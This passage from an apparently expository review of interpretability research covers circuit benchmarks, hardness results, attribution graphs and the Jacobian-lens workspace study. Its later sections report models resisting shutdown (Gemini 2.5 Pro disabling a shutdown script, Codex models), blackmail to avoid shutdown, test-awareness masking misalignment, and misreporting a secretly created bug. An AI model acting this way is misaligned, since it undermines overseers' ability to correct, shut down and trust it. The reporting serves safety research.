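However, compiled transformers are unusually tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables do not share dimensions unless someone compresses the model afterwards. In InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic by training transformers to contain a known circuit. During training, they swapped activations between runs, which is called activation patching, and taught the network to respond as the program would to the same swap. For example, if the activations for "is x" from a run on x x are inserted into a run on a a, the program reports 1 instead of 0, and the network should too. They also swapped activations outside the intended circuit and penalised the network if its output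 changed. One of their transformers does the indirect-object task with a circuit they chose in advance.

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks, including indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Most of its models are ordinary language models. One half of the benchmark covers methods for finding circuits, and scores them by how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The other half covers methods for finding where a model stores a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. It tests whether swapping that variable between two runs changes the answer as expected.

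In MIB's 2025 results, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations by training on such swaps. This gave it an advantage, because MIB uses the same kind of intervention for scoring. That advantage does not explain why features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

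The three resources differ in how much anyone knows about the right answer:

| | Where its models come from | Is there a true answer to compare with? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | A compiler writes the weights | Yes, the whole algorithm |
| InterpBench | Training makes the network follow a chosen circuit | Mostly. Researchers know which parts matter and what each passes on, as far as training succeeded, but not how each part computes it |
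| MIB | Mostly ordinary training on text | Only for an InterpBench model that it includes |

For the ordinary models, a high score on MIB therefore means that a method did better than other methods on a chosen measure. All the methods could still miss the same part of the mechanism.

### What success on a known system allows

If a method recovers the right circuit from a compiled transformer, researchers can conclude that it works on networks with that kind of structure. GPT-2 may be structured differently, and the method's output may not reveal the difference. For example, a method that looks for one attention head per step will do well on models built that way, but it may also return a neat list of heads from a model that spreads each step over many parts.

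Known systems are still the only place where researchers can count a method's mistakes directly. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 20 of which belong to the circuit. A method that finds 95% of the correct connections and wrongly includes 5% of the others would return 19 correct connections and 49 wrong ones. Most of the circuit it returns would be wrong despite these low error rates. Nobody could make this count in GPT-2, where the correct circuit isn't known. Error rates from the test network apply to GPT-2 only if the two networks are similar in the ways that affect the method, and that similarity is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

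A method's failure on a known system is usually more informative than its success, especially when that system is simpler than the real target. Failure can still mislead if the known system violates an assumption that holds in real networks. For example, sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features that share dimensions, and an uncompressed Tracr model has no such features.

### A mechanism already described in GPT-2

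One compromise is to test a new method on a mechanism that other researchers have already worked out in a real model. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (Goodfire, 2025) tries this with the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

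Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of GPT-2's MLP layers together. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder had 589,824 features, with about 79 active at a time. The researchers used it to draw an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence. They picked the most influential features and, for about 100 starting years, measured how each one affected the scores of all possible years.

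The method quickly found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. Several features were active just before the larger numbers in ordinary text, and one of these also responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the features did not reproduce the known mechanism:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90.
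- Some features worked only in a narrow range. One affected the scores only when the starting year was 11.
- One influential feature favoured *smaller* years, which is the opposite of what the task needs.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The narrow features may result from how the researchers chose them. They selected features using only the year 1711, so they would have missed any feature that works only for 90. With features for every starting year, a transcoder could produce correct answers from a large lookup table, even if GPT-2's own neurons follow a more general rule. Goodfire suggests that choosing features across many prompts might give a cleaner result.

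The researchers also did not intervene on the features. If the feature for 11 contributes what the diagram suggests, removing it should make GPT-2's answers worse for 1711 but not for 1750. This experiment would help show whether the feature reflects a step in GPT-2's computation or a peculiarity of the transcoder.

The comparison is also weak because the "known" mechanism is only a partial account, and the greater-than circuit did badly in Shi and colleagues' tests. When the transcoder and the earlier account disagree, nobody can be sure which one is wrong. Using a compiled transformer would remove this uncertainty, but the method would no longer be tested on a real language model.

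### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Better methods may also run into mathematical limits. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) responded to the microprocessor study by proposing a strict standard for understanding. Someone who has reverse engineered a system should be able to use a short description of it to find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a desired way. The description must be short so that nobody can meet the standard by storing a complete simulation and trying every possible change.

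They prove that no procedure can meet this standard for every possible system. This result does not apply to a network with a fixed number of layers. A computer stores the network's weights and inputs with limited precision, so one could in principle try every change on every input, but this would take too long in practice.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied that obstacle for the basic task of finding the smallest sufficient circuit. A circuit is *sufficient* for an input if it gives the same output as the full network after the rest of the network is removed. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

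Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm, even one that avoids checking every candidate, can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every case unless a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NP, is false. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proof takes a famous hard problem, deciding whether a group contains k people who all know each other, and turns it into a question about circuits. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other and two extra. For k = 3, the network has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exactly when three people all know each other. Those eight are the three people's neurons, the neurons for their three pairs and the two extras. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the problem about people, for which nobody has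 found a fast method.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions:

| What a researcher wants to find | For one input or a given set | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
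| A small set of neurons that, when patched, gives the network another input's output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot lose | Easy | Unknown |
| Neurons that are active for one set of inputs and not for another | Easy | Unknown |

The hard questions remain hard in general, even for shallow networks. They also remain hard if a slightly larger circuit is acceptable, because no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

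To make the circuit question easy, a researcher has to accept a circuit that may contain hundreds of neurons it does not need. The researcher can find one by removing neurons one by one, in any order. The full network gives the right output and, in any interesting case, the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. The circuit just before that point is sufficient and needs that neuron, but it may not need many of the others.

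Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods find circuits of roughly this kind. One method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes a component whenever doing so has little effect. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the score, so the method keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. This may partly explain why researchers keep finding unnecessary connections in published circuits.

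All these hardness results concern the *worst case*, meaning that no fast algorithm works on every possible network, including networks built to be difficult. An algorithm could fail on those difficult networks and still work on every network that anyone trains. Many problems of this type are manageable in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the single-input questions can be translated into logic puzzles for which good software already exists. Researchers may also accept a circuit whose output only approximates the network's, which some of the proofs do not allow for.

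Trained networks might have some regular structure that makes the search for circuits easier. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This is fairly weak evidence, since poor methods would give the same results even on networks that were easy to search. Compiled transformers can't resolve the question, because trained networks may lack the tidy structure of compiled ones.

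Checking a proposed circuit can be much easier than finding one. To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a given input, a researcher can run it once and compare its output with the full network's. Someone with a good hypothesis about where the circuit is can therefore skip the hard search, just as someone who knew about adders could have looked for one on the chip. Checking every input takes far more work, because even 40 yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations. A correct explanation of the algorithm can reduce the computation needed, as it did for some of Wu and colleagues' group-multiplication networks.

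## Claude models: tracing a computation, then testing the account

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a model as large as Claude. In two studies, Anthropic researchers narrowed the search in opposite ways. In the first, they traced which parts of the model led to its answers to individual prompts. In the second, they started with a theory from cognitive science and looked inside the model for something with the properties the theory describes.

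### How to draw an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the tracing method. The researchers first build a *replacement model* by training a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Goodfire tried on the greater-than task, and substituting it for the original model's MLP layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, after the researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

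A replacement that disagrees this often is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends, and hold those attention patterns fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, they add an *error term* equal to the difference. If the real layer writes 10 along some direction and the features supply 8, the error term supplies 2. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the error term would produce it even if the features supplied only 1 of the 10.

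With attention fixed, a feature contributes its activation multiplied by a connection weight to a later feature's input. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and all such contributions add up. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. No arrows lead into an error term, so the graph can show that something unexplained affected the answer but not where it came from.

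In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and from those features to others that promote "DAG".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An algorithm prunes it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and the researchers group them by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The final diagram therefore depends partly on their judgement of what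 matters.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers reverse the activations of one group of features and check whether later groups and the output change as the arrows predict. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Ameisen and colleagues report that such tests generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 + 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

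Like the graphs, these tests would miss any mechanism that works by changing where the model attends, because the researchers kept attention fixed during the interventions too. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect this is because it mainly affects attention.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one study, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

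The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The alternative was that it chose the rhyme first and wrote towards it. If the model improvised, there would be no reason to find features for a rhyme such as "rabbit" active at the line break, before the second line begins. The graph showed features for both "rabbit" and "habit" there, and traced them back to features for the sound that the new line had to match.

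The researchers then changed the apparent plan. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also inserted "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in about 70% of cases. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model can't have found it by searching for a rhyme at the end of the line, and the activity at the line break must have affected the ending.

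The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of what the model did. The published cases come from that quarter, so the study is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance, but not that most of its computations would be as clear if traced.

### Starting with a theory

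Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately, plus a shared workspace that holds only a little information at a time. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the specialised processes. People can report it, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it, while routine processing goes on outside the workspace. The researchers asked whether a language model has something that functions this way, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

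To find candidates, the researchers looked for representations that the model could put into words. They used Jacobians, which are tables that convert a small change in an activation into the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its use of that concept in that prompt. The researchers therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts. The resulting *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

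Averaging keeps consistent effects. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every context has an average effect of 2. A direction that raises it by 10 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 10 in the rest has an average effect of zero, so the lens does not detect it.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of J-lens directions could describe any activation. The *J-space* therefore contains only activations that combine a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The part of a typical activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of its variance.

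On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an equally strong "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens picked out the "ant" direction because that direction tends to make the model output "ant". But the model output "6", so later parts of it must have used "ant" as the input to another step. The "spider" direction could also have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap could have worked by changing the answer directly. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers, as it should if the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number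 of legs.

The lens also detected planned rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The J-lens does not use a transcoder, so this supports the earlier result without relying on the same features. It is weaker evidence that the plan shaped the rest of the line, because "morning" often goes with "light", so strengthening "light" could have made "morning" more likely by association. A line that needs "a" or "an" just before the rhyme would be a better test, since that choice depends on the first sound of the next word rather than its topic.

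### Which properties held

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that the theory gives to the contents of a workspace:

| Property | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report them | Swapped the item that the model was about to name, such as soccer, for another, such as rugby | The new item reached the top five candidates in 88% of trials |
| The model can control them | Told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | The lens showed "orange". Such concepts almost never appeared without an instruction, but sometimes appeared when the instruction was to ignore them |
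| The model reasons with them | Swapped the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The expected new answer came top in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Many processes can use them | Made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The expected answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
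| Routine processing does not need them | Swapped the language of a Spanish passage for French | Answers about the language changed, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish |

The lens is defined by its effects on words, so the first result partly follows from that definition. Comparing the J-space with the rest of the activation is more informative. The researchers extracted representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

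In the same comparison on two-step questions, the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials and the outside part in 28%. When the researchers stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space, its success rate fell to 6%. The results could easily have been the opposite. If any direction that carries a concept were enough for reasoning, the outside part should have worked at least as well as the inside part.

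The evidence for the fourth property was weaker, since most swaps of normal strength failed. Failures were most common when the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would limit the theory, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them, which would be a fault in the instrument. Without an independent way to tell which explanation is right, the failures are not evidence for or against the theory.

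The clearest results concern the fifth property. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it kept writing in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. In another experiment, the model had to keep lines of text to a set length. A swap changed the line length it reported from 46 characters to 65, but not where it broke the line.

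The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. This hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, but it seriously impaired two-step reasoning, translation and summarising. It also impaired performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, although the researchers describe one-step factual recall as automatic. Some TriviaQA questions may take more than one step, but nobody can say in advance which tasks should need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues accept this, and also suggest defining a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, which would make the fifth property true by definition.

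If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say in a situation should also change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. To test this prediction, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (fully admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

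Training on honest text might make a model more honest through something other than the J-space. To test this, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, close to the untrained model's, which stayed at 0.25. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the theory predicted an effect of training and removing the directions nearly eliminated it. On a second test, with deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing such directions raised it only to 0.23 and also made the untrained model worse, so the J-space seems to explain only some of that improvement.

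The model lacks some features of the brain's workspace. In the brain, information keeps circulating through recurrent loops, whereas a standard transformer passes it through each layer once. The researchers also did not show that processing outside the J-space happens in separate specialised modules. But they found something like the sudden commitment that the theory calls ignition. When they gave the model a blend of two country names, early layers represented each country in proportion to its share of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation was usually close to that for one country or the other. The measurement did not involve the J-lens, so the lens cannot have created the pattern.

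### What the lens is likely to find

However, the lens may have helped create some of the others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out which directions the averaging favours. They prove that a direction's strength in the lens is the product of three quantities: the average size of its effect on the final layer, how steady that effect is across later tokens, and how similar it is across contexts. On toy transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, they could roughly predict how the lens would rank the hidden variables.

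This weakens some of the structural evidence for a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and took this as a sign that the model broadcasts them. But the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, so one would expect strong amplification even without a workspace. It is also less surprising that concepts persist in the J-space from one token to the next if the lens favours steady effects.

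The small share of variance is also weak evidence that the workspace has a limited capacity, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share. Gurnee and colleagues tested capacity more directly by giving the model lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words it had read showed up in the lens at any time, however long the list grew. When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 showed up within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. The lens therefore seems to have been showing the category, so the number of words it shows is not a count of separate thoughts.

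None of this explains why a swap changes the model's answer about what language a passage is in, but not the language in which the model continues the passage. Ostrow and colleagues say their theory does not settle whether the J-space is a global workspace.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the average Jacobian would give the best linear prediction of the final layer if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Ostrow and colleagues point out that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian. In practice, the J-lens was worse than two older lenses at predicting the next token, but better at finding the unspoken steps. One of the older lenses is trained to predict the model's output, and on questions like the spider one it tends to show the final answer from early layers onwards.

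The lens favours concepts with consistent effects, which matters when people use it to check models for hidden intentions. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The unmodified model often said that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. The lens had identified directions that affected behaviour, but it could miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on context, and a concept with no single-token name may be hard to recognise in its output. The researchers therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect hidden intentions.

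### What could have proved each account wrong

The researchers began the rhyme study with two clear hypotheses and expected the one that turned out to be wrong, so it is less likely that they saw a plan because they were hoping for one. Suppressing "rabbit" could also have had no effect, which would have suggested that its presence at the line break was incidental.

The order of events is less clear in the workspace study. The theory is decades older than Claude, so nobody could have adjusted its list of properties to fit the model. But Gurnee and colleagues say that they searched only for representations the model could report, and then found that these also had the theory's other properties. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists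 who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions. Such questions probably improved the experiments, but they also mean that the final set of tests was not a list of predictions fixed in advance.

Each test could still have failed, but it is hard to say how many failures would have ruled out a workspace. The researchers treat the missing recurrence as a difference in implementation, and they suggest that faults in the lens may explain the failed swaps. The claim in the rhyme study was much smaller, and a single set of interventions could have refuted it.

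### Repeating the tests on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so people outside Anthropic cannot repeat either study on the original models, but they can use the same methods on open ones. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that draws attribution graphs and runs interventions. Anthropic also gave outsiders some graphs that it had not yet analysed. The main obstacle is that the library needs a transcoder already trained for the model (PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*). Goodfire found that even with a transcoder, the features may not match a known mechanism.

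The J-lens is easier to replicate. It needs no second network, and in Anthropic's tests it beat the older lenses with as few as ten prompts. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, carried out a much larger replication at the software company Intercom's Fin AI Research. They ran eleven families of intervention experiments on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer. The other two send information through the same layers repeatedly, which brings them closer to the recurrent loops in the original theory. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core, which ran 16 times in these experiments.

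Wang and Reid conclude that both looped models have a workspace. Ouro rebuilds the contents in each loop, so a swap works only if the researchers maintain it through all the remaining loops. Huginn instead carries its contents forward, but a swap affects only about the next two loops. Huginn also failed one version of the report test. It put its own intermediate results into words in 98% of trials, but in 97 attempts it never reported a concept the researchers had inserted, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had done so in most trials.

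Wang and Reid link this failure to training. Ouro's training rewarded it for having a readable prediction at the end of every loop, while Huginn's rewarded only the final output. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and in which layers they repeat, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. One could test the explanation by training two copies of Huginn that differ only in whether they must produce a readable prediction after each loop.

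The replication also showed that results can depend heavily on how researchers use the lens. Two of Wang and Reid's findings came from reading the top eight words, and neither held up when they measured the J-space by combining a few directions, as the original study did. In another experiment, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. If they had stopped at one, they would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need the J-space for that task.

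## Research programmes that divide the work between the two routes

In most cases so far, researchers combined the two routes without much planning. One group reverse engineered a network, and another later explained or challenged the findings. Some researchers now want to organise this exchange, while others doubt that the goal behind it is worth pursuing.

### A physics and a biology of networks

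Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest plan in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is taking shape. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

Results in learning mechanics are quantitative predictions that an experiment could contradict, usually about totals or averages rather than individual weights. One example concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a bowl, ½sw², where w is a weight's distance from the bottom and s is the curvature. One step changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η = 0.1 and s = 15, the new value is −0.5w, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If s = 25,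 the new value is −1.5w, and every step takes the weight further away. The boundary between these two behaviours is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

In real networks, the curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that its largest value tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Others later explained that it stops rising because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has a full quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks. The formula is precise and easy to test, but it doesn't describe what the network is learning to do.

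Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory is too low-level to explain the meaning of a network's computations by itself. They want it to test four assumptions that reverse engineers usually take for granted. The cases in earlier sections show why each one matters:

| Assumption | Meaning | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | Features are directions in the activations | Linear probes read Othello discs well as "mine" or "the opponent's", but badly as black or white |
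| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies particular parts of the network | Other heads took over when researchers removed GPT-2's name movers |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters on few inputs | Five features fit in two dimensions only if they are rarely active together |
| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler ones | Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude changed the number of legs |

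A theory would establish when each assumption holds and whether it follows from the data and the training process. The toy model of superposition does this for sparsity on a small scale. Simon and colleagues list doing this for large models as one of their open directions.

They also want theory to explain how mechanisms form, and hope it can do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. Reverse engineering would in turn give theorists phenomena to explain. This has already happened with induction heads and the waves in modular addition, which theorists studied because reverse engineers had found them.

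But these successes come from small networks and artificial tasks. Simon and colleagues expect a mature learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in order to get a simple theory of realistic ones. The two fields have therefore cooperated best in settings that the finished theory may not cover.

One objection the paper answers is that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that more people now work on the problem and that major sciences took decades to develop. These points explain why a theory might still emerge, but they would be equally true if there were no theory to find. The paper's list of successful predictions is better evidence.

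Another objection is that theorists understand only very simple models. The reply is that partial theories are already useful. For example, theory shows how to choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one, which saves expensive trial runs. But this result concerns how to train a model, so it gives little reason to expect a theory of the model's algorithms.

Some people think the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. Modular addition supports their reply, because the theorists could derive the waves only by using the mathematical structure of the task, and nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text. Simon and colleagues also doubt that AI will soon work out the theory alone and expect the main advances to come from people working with AI, but they give little evidence for this forecast. They also argue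 that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI systems, and this argument holds whether people or AI discover the theory.

### Measuring how much room a solution has

Developmental interpretability has a similar aim but uses different mathematics, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Its main measure is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. A trained network's weights lie in a region of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. The volume of this region is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ describes how fast the region shrinks as ε decreases.

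The absolute-value networks from the first section are an example. Fixing the weights going into their ReLU units leaves three adjustable weights, and the perfect solutions lie along a line. The region within ε of perfect is a tube around that line. Its width is proportional to √ε in two directions, so its volume is proportional to ε, and λ = 1. If there were only one perfect solution, the region would be a ball with a volume proportional to ε^1.5, and λ would be 1.5. Dividing ε by 100 divides the tube's volume by 100 and the ball's by 1,000.

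According to the theory, a Bayesian learner with n training examples favours the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 169 and 257, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 examples, they are about 1,092 and 776, and the complex one wins. The learner should therefore switch abruptly from one to the other as the data increase.

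Real networks learn by gradient descent, which does not necessarily behave like a Bayesian learner, so researchers have to check whether training shows similar transitions. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer and divided the training into five stages according to how the estimate changed. Induction heads formed in the fourth stage. This timing suggests that λ can indicate when something is changing inside a network. The researchers had to use measures of previous-token and induction heads that came from reverse engineering to find out what was changing.

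The absolute-value example shows why λ cannot replace those measures. The two-sided network and the doubling network use different algorithms, but λ is 1 for both because it is 1 everywhere on the line of solutions.

### Giving up on complete explanations

Both of these programmes aim to understand networks in general. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* why it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. The team now starts from problems that matter for making very capable AI safe, and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

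Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did not need to find a circuit for recognising tests, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than one they found by simpler means.

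The meaning of the 8% still depends on what the direction represents. If it also represents something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it might have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but worth checking. One check would be to subtract the direction in situations the model already believes are real. If the model behaved worse there too, the direction would be affecting more than whether the model suspects a test.

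In another of its examples, the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. A later study by another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after a similar clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

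The pragmatic approach allows hypothesis-driven science. The team accepts a prediction such as "this intervention will have that effect" as a proxy task, provided the question matters to the larger goal. But the team asks for a stronger justification for work on toy models or GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to current models. Much of what researchers know about testing explanations comes from those models, where they could check thoroughly.

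Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that planning research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had developed them. Looking only for work that has an impact within ten years would have made such predictions even harder.

The team had partly conceded this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its value justifies. They recommend exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then deciding whether to continue. Another commenter replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from small improvements.

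Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen because they succeeded. To know whether curiosity is a good strategy, we would have to count the equally curious people who found nothing. Induction heads are a more modest example in Ngo's favour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points out that discovering them led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers relying on a proxy task chosen in advance might well have missed that use.

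### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each print gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

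Gao thinks progress towards the ambitious goal can be measured. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from an explanation, or test a circuit by causal scrubbing, and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest such tests he knows of. He takes this as a sign that the field has demanding targets to work towards, though one would also expect these scores if the goal were impossible.

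His own attempt changes the networks instead of the tools. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections for a researcher to follow. Sparsity also addresses a problem that clean features do not solve. Anthropic has pointed out that two features in an ordinary network can have a strong connection that does nothing useful, because all features share the same limited space.

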